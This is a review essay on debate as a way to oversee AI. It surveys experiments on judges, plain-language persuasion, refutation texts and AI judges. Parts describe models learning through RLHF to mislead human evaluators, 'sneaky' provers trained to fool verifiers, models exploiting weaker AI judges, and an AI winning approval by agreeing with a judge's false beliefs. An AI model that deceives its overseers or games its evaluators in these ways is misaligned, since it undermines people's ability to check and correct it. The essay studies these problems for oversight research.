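According to the judges' comments, one worked through the calculation step by step and didn't need to trust anybody, while others looked for warning signs in what the speakers wrote. In one consultancy, the function counted sentences that begin with the word "I", and the consultant had to defend the answer 1 for the input "Hello world". When the judge repeatedly asked for a reason, the consultant said that the input met the condition in an "abstract" and "metaphorical" sense, and the judge rejected the answer. Another consultant claimed that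 14 is less than 5. Some debaters admitted that their own answer was implausible.

These signs worked because the models lied badly. One judge also leaned towards a consultant because it kept giving the same evidence however the question was put. That consultant's answer was right, but a better liar could easily have been just as consistent.

The researchers stopped the project. They think the high accuracy in consultancy shows that the test failed, so they don't regard the project as a negative result for debate. They wanted to study experts who could exploit a novice's ignorance, but their models couldn't do this. GPT-4 Turbo kept its arguments vague even when the researchers asked for the values of particular variables. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. Harder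 questions reduced the refusals but also led the honest debater to make more mistakes. Giving the dishonest side a false step-by-step record of the program's run helped only a little.

They were also disappointed by how little the judges searched, which was only about one to two times per session. Many of these searches were useless. Some judges searched for the name of a variable, which the programmer can choose freely, because they didn't know it wasn't a command in the language. A reader of the post suggested that judges could ask both debaters what to search for. That would help judges choose search terms, but they would still have to understand the results.

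The researchers thought the experiment might have worked with a model that had not been trained against deception, but they had no good way to get one. The pilots therefore do not show whether non-programmers can judge a debate in which one debater is a competent liar.

### What a quotation can settle

Suppose a judge must decide whether a character in a story knew before takeoff that her ship was damaged. One debater quotes a line in which she reports the damage to the captain, and software confirms that the line comes from a scene before the launch. The judge can read English and knows what it means to report damage, so the quotation supplies the only information the judge lacked.

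Quoting a program is much less useful to a judge who can't read code. One function in the first NYU pilot takes two numbers, x and base. While x is above zero, the function divides x by base, writes the remainder in front of the digits it already has, and then runs `x -= base`. The judge had to say what the function returns when x is 8 and base is 3. A debater could accurately quote `x -= base`, but the judge could already see that line.

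The judge needs to know that `x -= base` subtracts 3 from x, which takes x from 8 to 5 to 2 and then below zero. The remainder is 2 each time, so the function returns 222. If the instruction divided x by 3 and dropped the remainder, the function would write 8 in base 3 and return 22, the other answer on offer. A dishonest debater could quote the instruction correctly but say that it divides. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned this function.

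The judge could settle that dispute by looking up one symbol and doing some arithmetic. Some skill gaps consist of a few missing facts, which a reference work that the judge trusts can supply. A longer program is harder because the judge has to combine dozens of such facts while keeping track of values that change. Michael and colleagues mention a still harder case, the intuition that experts build up from very many examples. A radiologist's sense that a shadow is suspicious is one such intuition, and there may be no text that a debater could quote to support it.

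To measure how much quotations helped when the story was hidden, Khan and colleagues had debaters use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding arguments made it less accurate. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, selected passages also helped and arguments did not. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

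If judges of hidden-text debates get most of their help from quotations, their success is weak evidence that debate would help a judge who already has the material. Only the arguments can help that judge, and they contributed least in the experiments with stories. Elasky and colleagues likewise attribute the earlier successes partly to finding evidence rather than checking it better.

The human debates complicate this explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters did together, yet their judges were less accurate. The extra quotation did not make up for the lack of an opponent who could quote passages the consultant would rather leave out. When a judge lacks expertise, an opponent can similarly point to the line of a program that matters, but this helps only if the judge can tell that the line means what the opponent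 says.

### Rival explanations for the weaker results

A skill gap could explain why debate helped less when nothing was hidden, but the experiments also differed in how much time judges had, what the researchers compared debate with, and how well the debaters argued.

Lack of time probably explains little. When Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds in a pilot, accuracy hardly changed, and in the main experiment most judges answered before their 90 seconds were up. Judges given five minutes didn't benefit from the arguments either. For an AI judge, the nearest equivalent to extra time is writing out its reasoning before the verdict. Kenton and colleagues found that this made no difference or lowered accuracy. But none of the experiments gave a judge the days or weeks it might take to learn to program.

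The choice of baseline matters more. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on the text tasks even when nothing was hidden, but half of their consultants had to defend a wrong answer, which can pull a judge below the accuracy they would have reached alone. In an invented example, a judge answers 70% of questions correctly without help. A consultant raises this to 90% when defending the right answer and lowers it to 40% when defending the wrong one, for an average of 65%. If the judge scores 70% after a debate, debate beats consultancy by five points but doesn't improve on the judge's unaided accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Sudhir and colleagues have criticised this kind of consultancy as a benchmark.

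Part of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests this with "double consultancy", in which two consultants defend opposite answers without responding to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%, so letting the two sides answer each other barely improved accuracy there.

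Comparing debate with a judge who works alone avoids both problems, but it makes hidden-text experiments look better for a different reason. A judge who can't see the story starts near 50% accuracy and has more room to improve than a judge who can see the question and may already know the answer. The difference in gains between the two kinds of task therefore overstates how badly debate handles a skill gap.

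Debater quality explains some of the weak results but not all of them. In both pilots of the code debates, the dishonest debaters were bad at lying, and Khan and colleagues attributed two thirds of the wrong verdicts in their human-judged debates partly to poor quotations by the honest side. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls the lack of positive results without hidden texts a little disappointing. He thinks models were not yet good at debating or judging, and that developers might have to put as much effort into training them for these tasks as they put into RLHF.

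Better debaters may not be enough, however. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate when an article was hidden, but that the choice of debater mattered less when nothing was hidden. They suggest this is because judges who can see everything depend less on the debaters. In many of the logic debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had already found the flaw, so the failure lay with the judge.

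The effects of the task and of the debaters' quality are hard to separate. A long story contains passages that seem to support a wrong answer, so even a mediocre debater can build a case for it. Simple sums and short programs don't offer a dishonest debater this kind of support. If researchers choose harder problems, the honest debater starts to make mistakes too, as happened in the second pilot of the code debates. Stronger models reduce this difficulty. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge, and found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. The results from 2024 therefore don't show that debate is useless without a hidden text.

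To isolate the effect of the gap, an experiment would have to keep the questions and debaters the same and change only what the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues came closest with GPQA, which they used in two forms. In one, the judge and debaters saw the same science question. In the other, the debaters also had an expert's explanation of the right answer, which they could quote to the judge. The second form creates an information gap, but it also gives the debaters knowledge they lacked in the first. If judges do better with it, the quotations may have helped them, or the explanation may have helped the honest debater understand the question.

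## Whether easier explanations make judges more accurate or only more confident

A judge who can already see all the material gains little from quotations and depends on the debaters' explanations. Developers might therefore train AI systems to explain themselves in plainer words. This may free working memory for checking the argument. But plain wording also changes how much readers trust a text and their own judgment of it, and it can do so whether or not the text is correct.

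### The easiness effect

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople short texts arguing for causal claims about medicine. One version of each text was full of technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Both versions covered the same complicated subject, so readers needed as much medical knowledge to assess one as the other. After reading the plain version, laypeople agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more and were less keen to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

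This effect also occurs with real journalism. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which 73 Germans with varied educational backgrounds agreed more readily and more confidently with reports for the general public than with reports for specialists.

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, describe two possible causes. A reader who follows a text easily may conclude that the subject is simple too. Or easy reading may make a statement feel familiar, and people tend to believe familiar statements. Telling a judge that the subject is complicated addresses the first cause but might do nothing about the second.

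Plain wording may also help some false claims more than true ones. In the cancer screening dispute, anyone can follow the wrong reply, but a novice has to work through nine parts to follow the correct argument, and simpler vocabulary doesn't reduce that number.

### Claims that readers already believe

Most early experiments used invented claims so that readers would have no prior opinion. In 2021, Scharrer and colleagues tested readers who already had one. Their sample was 43 German students who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change and who did not study related sciences. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, as if to advise a friend who was writing an essay. Two texts attributed climate change to human activity (methane emissions or the clearing of forests), and the other two attributed it to natural causes (the sun's cycles or changes in the Earth's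 orbit).

One text of each kind was easy and the other difficult. The researchers changed only the supporting explanation and stated the claim plainly in every text, so students could tell at once whether they agreed with it. The students gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Believed claim, easy text | Believed claim, difficult text | Disbelieved claim, easy text | Disbelieved claim, difficult text |
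|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

The wording affected every rating students gave after reading if they already believed the claim, but had no significant effect on any rating if they didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a weak effect for claims they didn't already believe, and for agreement, the difference in the wording's effect between the two kinds of claim was only borderline significant (p = 0.066).

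Agreement with claims the students already believed barely rose after the easy text, from 5.58 to 5.63, and fell by half a point after the difficult one. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a difficult text reminds readers how little they know, as does a text that contradicts their beliefs. About a third of the students gave poor comprehensibility as a reason for their verdict on a difficult text, while few mentioned comprehensibility after an easy one.

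These students were right about climate change, so the averages also allow a rough check on accuracy. Before reading, they rated the broadly true claims above the false ones by 2.95 points in the easy condition and 2.42 in the difficult one. After reading, the margins were 2.47 and 1.84, both smaller by about half a point, so the easy wording made almost no difference to how well the students separated true claims from false ones.

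A judge with a misconception could fare worse. If the pattern holds for false beliefs, writing plainly helps a dishonest debater who agrees with the judge but not the honest opponent. Scharrer and colleagues warn that easy explanations may strengthen misconceptions, but they did not test anyone who held the opposite view of climate change.

An earlier experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael gave a different result for political policies. Simple language made people more favourable to policies that matched their politics and firmer in rejecting opposing ones. Scharrer and colleagues point out that the simple language may just have made it easier to see which side a policy was on.

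### Plain-language videos

Salzmann and colleagues tested for the effect with animated videos. Their 179 participants were mostly university students, and none studied psychology. Each watched four videos of about two minutes that presented published psychology studies. One group heard the scientific abstracts read aloud. The other heard plain-language summaries, which researchers write for the public, and saw simpler pictures.

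| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain-language summary | Scientific abstract |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is right | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. Even the plain-language group rated its ability to evaluate the studies below the midpoint of the scale, so these viewers were less unsure than the others but still not confident. They were about as willing as the others to watch more on the topic or read the full paper. Their extra trust was not necessarily a mistake, since all four videos described real research.

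Some participants first watched a 4.5-minute video that explained the causes and dangers of the easiness effect and suggested ways to resist it. The video made no significant difference to their trust in the summaries (an average of 4.75 with the video and 4.90 without) or their confidence in evaluating the studies (3.26 and 3.33).

Longer videos, often of half an hour or more, have reduced other biases, such as the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Those videos used scenes from everyday life, which the video tested by Salzmann and colleagues did not. The researchers also note that their participants were unsupervised and may not have watched closely. A longer course for paid judges might therefore work, but a short briefing at the start of a debate probably would not.

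### Warnings and signs of controversy

According to the review by Salzmann and colleagues, telling readers that a claim is controversial weakened the effect of plain wording on agreement and on readers' trust in their own decision, but not on credibility or on the wish to consult an expert. Warning readers that a topic is very complex also reduced the effect only partly.

In another experiment, false texts had labels marking their content as disputed by independent fact-checkers. The labels made readers believe the texts less and made them more eager to ask an expert, but readers still found easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. Attributing a text to an obviously unreliable source did not remove this effect either.

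In a debate, the opponent always disputes the claim, which gives judges a sign that the claim is controversial. This might make them trust a fluent speaker less. Their verdicts would become more accurate only if this reduced their trust in wrong explanations more than in right ones.

Flemming, Feinkohl and colleagues (2015) studied doubt of this kind in *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science*. They had 48 people read two texts about treating severe depression with electrodes in the brain. Some participants first read about the benefits of the procedure and others about its risks. They all then read a favourable article, which mentioned that the study was small and had no control group. The more a reader thought the two texts conflicted, the more tentative they considered the findings (standardised slope β = 0.51) and the less credible they found the article (β = −0.37). On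 average, a reader one standard deviation higher in perceived conflict rated the findings about half a standard deviation more tentative.

The findings were tentative, so the doubt was justified. But every participant read about the same weak study. They might have doubted a large, careful trial just as much, as Levett and Kovera's mock jurors did with good research when an opposing expert replied to it.

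In a second experiment with 61 students, Flemming and colleagues measured general self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with difficult problems. Students who scored higher saw the same findings as less tentative and more credible. Developers who pick judges for their self-assurance could therefore choose people who overlook the limits of the evidence.

### When scientific style is more convincing

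In other experiments, laypeople rated a text as more credible when it had features of scientific writing, such as references and details of methods, even though these features can make a text harder to read.

In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, a preregistered study by Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 1,467 lay readers each read four short research summaries. The researchers separately varied how easy the summaries were to understand and how scientific their style was. According to Salzmann and colleagues' account of the study, scientific style raised the texts' credibility but ease did not. A later study by Jonas and Rosman found that ease can offset the influence of scientific style, particularly when the content is not very complex. Salzmann and colleagues think the cartoon format they used may have hidden the signs of science that readers would otherwise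 have noticed.

The conflict between these results matters less to a protocol designer than it seems. A debater can combine the two styles by citing three studies in short, familiar words. Requiring technical language wouldn't solve the problem either, because the mock jurors who heard technical testimony relied more on the witness's credentials.

### Trust without an answer key

Almost all of these experiments measured how much people believed a text and how sure they felt, so they can't show whether plain wording helps people tell true claims from false ones. The experiment with fact-checkers' labels suggests that plain wording makes people accept more false claims, but it included no true claims for comparison.

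Irrelevant information about the brain also tends to make people find an explanation of behaviour more satisfying. Research on this effect does compare good explanations with bad ones. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, experts were no more accurate than non-experts at telling the two apart. The paper suggests that experts may overestimate what they know about their own field.

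According to *Generics in science communication*, laypeople rated scientific conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than experts did. The experts' greater caution does not necessarily mean they were more accurate. They may have noticed real limitations, or they may have been stricter with everything they read.

### Training answers to win approval

Unlike the writers in these experiments, AI systems in training learn from their readers' verdicts. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made readers more likely to accept wrong answers without making the model much better at its tasks. The model's writing style changed in opposite directions on the two tasks.

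On the reading questions, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more coherent after RLHF. Before RLHF, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. On the programming task, its wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job). The ten evaluators, all students with programming experience, had to rely more on running tests. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after it. They also spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

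After RLHF, people also became more certain that wrong answers were right. Readers more often said they were 100% sure, while the programmers mostly moved to 75%. Wen and colleagues advise caution with these figures because their payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%".

More recently, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned whether ordinary RLHF would have had this effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which was too little to answer about 86–88% of the questions. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward only answers that sounded plausible.

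Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading setups with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly while the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not fully explain the original result.

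They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The model's answers misled evaluators on the reading task even though the evaluators had the passage. It is now unclear how often a better training setup would produce such answers. Wen and colleagues had found that a model trained on true correctness misled people much less often and became more accurate.

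### Training answers to be checked

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that a weaker judge can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The verifier was less capable than the prover, but no information was hidden from it.

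Training proceeded in rounds. First the verifier learned from solutions by earlier versions of the prover, using an answer key. Then the prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it had to write a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role a wrong one that did so. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. In the theoretical version of the game, the reward r satisfies two conditions:

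r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

The first condition rewards a helpful prover for being convincing only when its solution is correct, so the prover can never gain by giving up correctness to be more convincing. RLHF lacks this protection because approval is the whole reward. But the first condition requires someone to know the right answers, at least for the training problems.

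People then checked solutions under a time limit. Training a prover for correctness alone gave the most accurate solutions, but people found them hard to evaluate. The two-role training made the verifier harder to fool. It also made people more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

Kirchner and colleagues see this as promising for oversight, because solutions that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to people. But the two results for human readers do not by themselves show that people became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and a sneaky prover's are wrong, so people who accepted more of everything would produce the same pattern. The method is most useful if developers can be sure that the model they deploy has kept to the helpful role. Most adults can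 also do grade-school mathematics, so these readers were limited more by time than by skill.

Training the helpful prover to write clearly also meant that it solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to solve problems, and a translator learns to rewrite each solution in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation should leave the mistake where the judge can find it. A translator that repaired the reasoning around a wrong answer would hide the mistake, so they designed the game to reward faithfulness as well as checkability.

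### The judge's ability or the gap

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that an AI judge's verdicts get worse during training when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the difference in ability causes this or whether the judge's own ability matters more. Wang paired two small models with eight AI judges, in 12 combinations. The models learned to solve grade-school math problems, and the judges assessed the solutions without an answer key.

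The judges accepted more and more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded this. But when the judges supplied the reward, no model's accuracy on new problems improved by more than four percentage points. The larger model improved by 5.4 points when its reward came from the true answers. The smaller one did not clearly improve even with that reward, so its results can't be due to the judges alone.

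Wang measured each judge's ability before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. If plausibility follows the two bell curves behind d′, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a d′ of 1 gives about 0.76.

Training misled judges less when they had a higher AUC (rank correlation −0.69). But even the best judge, with its threshold fixed at the start, accepted about a fifth of wrong answers before training and about half later on. The other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99% of wrong answers.

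The gap between judge and model was a worse predictor of when the judge gave way. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model gave way sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed, and it was about as good at mathematics as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who are clearly less able than the model they assess.

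Size alone is not a reliable guide for developers choosing an AI judge. Larger judges did better within each model family, but performance varied widely among judges of similar size from different families. Testing judges on questions with known answers would be more informative, although a judge that scores well before training may not stay accurate once models are trained against it. Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models in training still learned to exploit the more accurate AI verifiers of mathematics, especially those that developers had fine-tuned for that task.

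## Whether debate corrects what a judge already wrongly believes

Someone who knows nothing about quantum computers is usually aware of it, and may hesitate or ask a question. A judge who is sure that nobody has ever built one has no reason to do either, because a misconception feels like knowledge and the judge doesn't notice that anything is missing. The honest debater then has to convince the judge that the belief is false, as well as explain what is true.

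### Refutation texts

Education researchers use the term "conceptual change" for replacing a mistaken understanding with a better one. In a 1982 account by Posner and colleagues, learners have to become dissatisfied with their old idea before they will give it up.

A refutation text is meant to produce that dissatisfaction. The writer states the misconception, says it is wrong, and explains what is right. For example, the writer might say, "Many people think antibiotics cure colds. They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act against bacteria." An ordinary textbook passage would contain only the explanation, which a reader could learn while still expecting antibiotics to help.

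Psychologists who study memory offer a second reason this might work. Old beliefs stay in long-term memory even after a correction. When a reader sees the misconception and the correction close together, both are in working memory at once, so the reader can compare them. The correct idea is more likely to come to mind next time.

Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. People who read a refutation text scored higher on accurate beliefs (g = 0.37) and lower on inaccurate ones (g = −0.38) than people who read another text on the same subject. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average reader of a refutation text scored higher on accurate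 beliefs than about 64% of the other readers.

Refutation texts also outperformed comparison texts that presented both sides of an issue without refuting either, by 0.55 standard deviations in one analysis and 0.34 in another that took earlier scores into account. So a reader who sees both views still benefits from having the false one refuted. The researchers also looked for signs that refutation often backfires by making people cling to the misconception, and found none.

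Effects varied widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval for accurate beliefs ran from −0.53 to 1.26, so a new study could easily find no benefit, and none of the 26 factors that Danielson and colleagues examined explained the variation. They also distinguish correcting a fact from changing a concept. A reader who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility may understand no more about viruses or fertility than before.

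These texts were written to correct errors and nobody replied to them, whereas in a debate the other side can reply. A dishonest debater can also use the same three steps against a true belief.

### Debates on ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct false beliefs under these conditions. They used topics that few people know much about, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. They analysed 507 human judgments from five experimental conditions, and each person judged one debate or consultancy.

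A judge first chose between a true and a false general view of the topic, then between two specific claims, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claims for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. But each had to argue from the general view behind its claim, so a judge with the false view would see one debater defend it and the other contradict it.

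| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy raised confidence the most, while accuracy fell slightly but not significantly.

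The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups started almost ten points apart. Judges across all the human conditions averaged 48.5% before reading any arguments, so the debate group's 41.3% was probably partly bad luck, and some of its rise may be regression to the mean. The groups' final figures also differ less than their changes do. Fisher's exact test comparing 53 of 92 with 39 of 80 gives a p-value of about 0.3, and 53 of 92 is itself consistent with random guessing.

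The judges' changes of mind are better evidence that the debates had an effect. Judges who had simply guessed again would have abandoned right answers about half the time. After a debate, only 4 of the 38 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

Accuracy rose most among judges who began with the false general view, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true view. Neither change is significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. Even after the debate, judges who began with the false view picked the wrong claim more often than the right one, so the typical judge with a misconception would have given a bad training signal.

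Some of the judges listed as holding a false belief were probably guessing. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics partly because people hold weaker beliefs about them. Judges with no opinion still had to pick one of the two general views, and before the debate, judges' answers to specific questions matched their general view only 67% of the time. For those who were guessing, the debate may have supplied information they lacked, such as the fact that Concorde carried passengers faster than sound.

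### Related questions and confidence

If debate brings about conceptual change, a judge who learns that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. After the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

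Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because judges who answered about the debated claim itself finished at nearly the same level (57.6%). But the result was not significantly better than chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups was about −15 to +13 points. Debaters also had to argue from a general view, which made transfer easier because the debates stated the fact that the related questions depended on. A debater free to choose its arguments might never mention that fact.

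Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than confident ones. This fits the idea that a firm misconception is harder to correct, but the difference was not significant either. Confidence after the debate was a more useful sign of accuracy. In a larger pool that included judges who later discussed the case, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75.

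### Strong opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge debates about COVID-19, a subject on which most people already had firm views. They selected 34 judges with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Experts had checked the 121 claims under debate against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued as both debater and consultant, and could cite sources in either role. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds in which they could ask questions.

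| Share of right answers, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics' was 4.7 points higher. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Neither the 4.7-point advantage nor the interaction between belief and protocol (p = 0.13) was statistically significant.

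Before they read anything, the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. A person's general view of the pandemic therefore did little to predict whether they were wrong on a particular claim. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still misjudge whether a homemade cloth mask is as good as a surgical one.

The consultancies show more clearly what happens when a speaker agrees with a judge's mistake. The next table shows how often the judge's final answer was the one the consultant had defended.

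| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defended the judge's first answer | 89.6% | 81.1% |
| Consultant attacked the judge's first answer | 74.7% | 50.7% |

Judges were 24 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one when the consultant argued against what they already believed. The difference was under nine points when the consultant agreed with them.

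The top right figure shows the danger that misconceptions pose in training. An AI system that finds out what its judge wrongly believes, and agrees, would win about four times in five. The bottom left figure is more hopeful, since the consultant persuaded three quarters of mistaken judges to change their answer. Much like a refutation text, that consultant corrected a misconception with nobody there to dispute the correction.

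### What debate adds to a single speaker

In debates, mistaken judges changed their minds less readily than that. Rahman and colleagues divided judges by their initial confidence. The table shows what share of wrong answers became right and what share of right answers became wrong.

| Initial confidence | Wrong to right, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy | Right to wrong, debate | Right to wrong, consultancy |
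|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers at similar rates, with no significant differences, but debate changed significantly fewer right answers to wrong ones at every level of confidence. The judgments that Carro and colleagues collected follow the same pattern. Debate corrected 35% of the judges who started wrong and consultancy corrected 41%, but consultancy led 44% of those who started right to a wrong answer, compared with 11% for debate.

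When debate beats consultancy with judges who already hold a belief about the answer, it does so mainly by protecting beliefs that were already true. The opposing debater weakens the attack on a true belief, but also gives a judge with a false belief reasons to keep it. Two thirds of the judges who were firmly convinced of a wrong answer about COVID-19 still gave it after hearing the case against it.

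### Beliefs given by instruction

Developers who use AI models as judges want to know whether these models correct their mistakes in the same way. Models have already learned most of the facts in these experiments, so Carro and colleagues told some models what to believe. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No belief assigned | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
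|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

With no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. When assigned a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards it, whether it was true or false. Claude's shifts in this table are small enough to be chance, but they were larger when the final question concerned a related claim (from 14.6% to 5.6% with a false belief). The same pattern appeared again when Claude judged in panels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth whether their assigned belief was true or false.

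An instructed belief probably doesn't work like a human misconception, which makes these results less alarming. The instructions told the judge to answer "authentically" from the assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to a false belief under these rules may just be playing the assigned role. A person with a misconception has no such instructions and can use anything else they know to test the debaters' claims. Carro and colleagues accept that their mixed results may partly reflect how models resolve conflicting instructions.

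The mistakes that models made with no assigned belief are a closer match to what a judge already wrongly believes. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 initial errors after the debate and made 2 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of 28 and made 17 new ones. The choice of model seems to matter a great deal, though these counts are small and include most claims twice because each debate ran in two orders.

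Smaller open models had a simpler problem, a bias towards whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because of this bias. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 27.3% when it came second.

Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate their human judges more fully by giving GPT-4o each person's age, politics and other traits along with their views on COVID-19. After debates, the imitations were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. The imitations gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating in 66.1% of cases, slightly less often than GPT-4o with no persona (67.9%). Developers therefore can't yet use a model's imitation of people with a particular misconception to find out how those people will judge a debate.

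### Panels of judges

Combining the votes of several judges might cancel out their individual misconceptions. Carro and colleagues examined this using votes they had already collected, sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for human judges in the experiment.

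Most of that rise comes from the debate, because the groups also voted beforehand. Individual judges in a largely overlapping pool reached 61.3% on their own. Voting adds little when judges are only slightly better than chance. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

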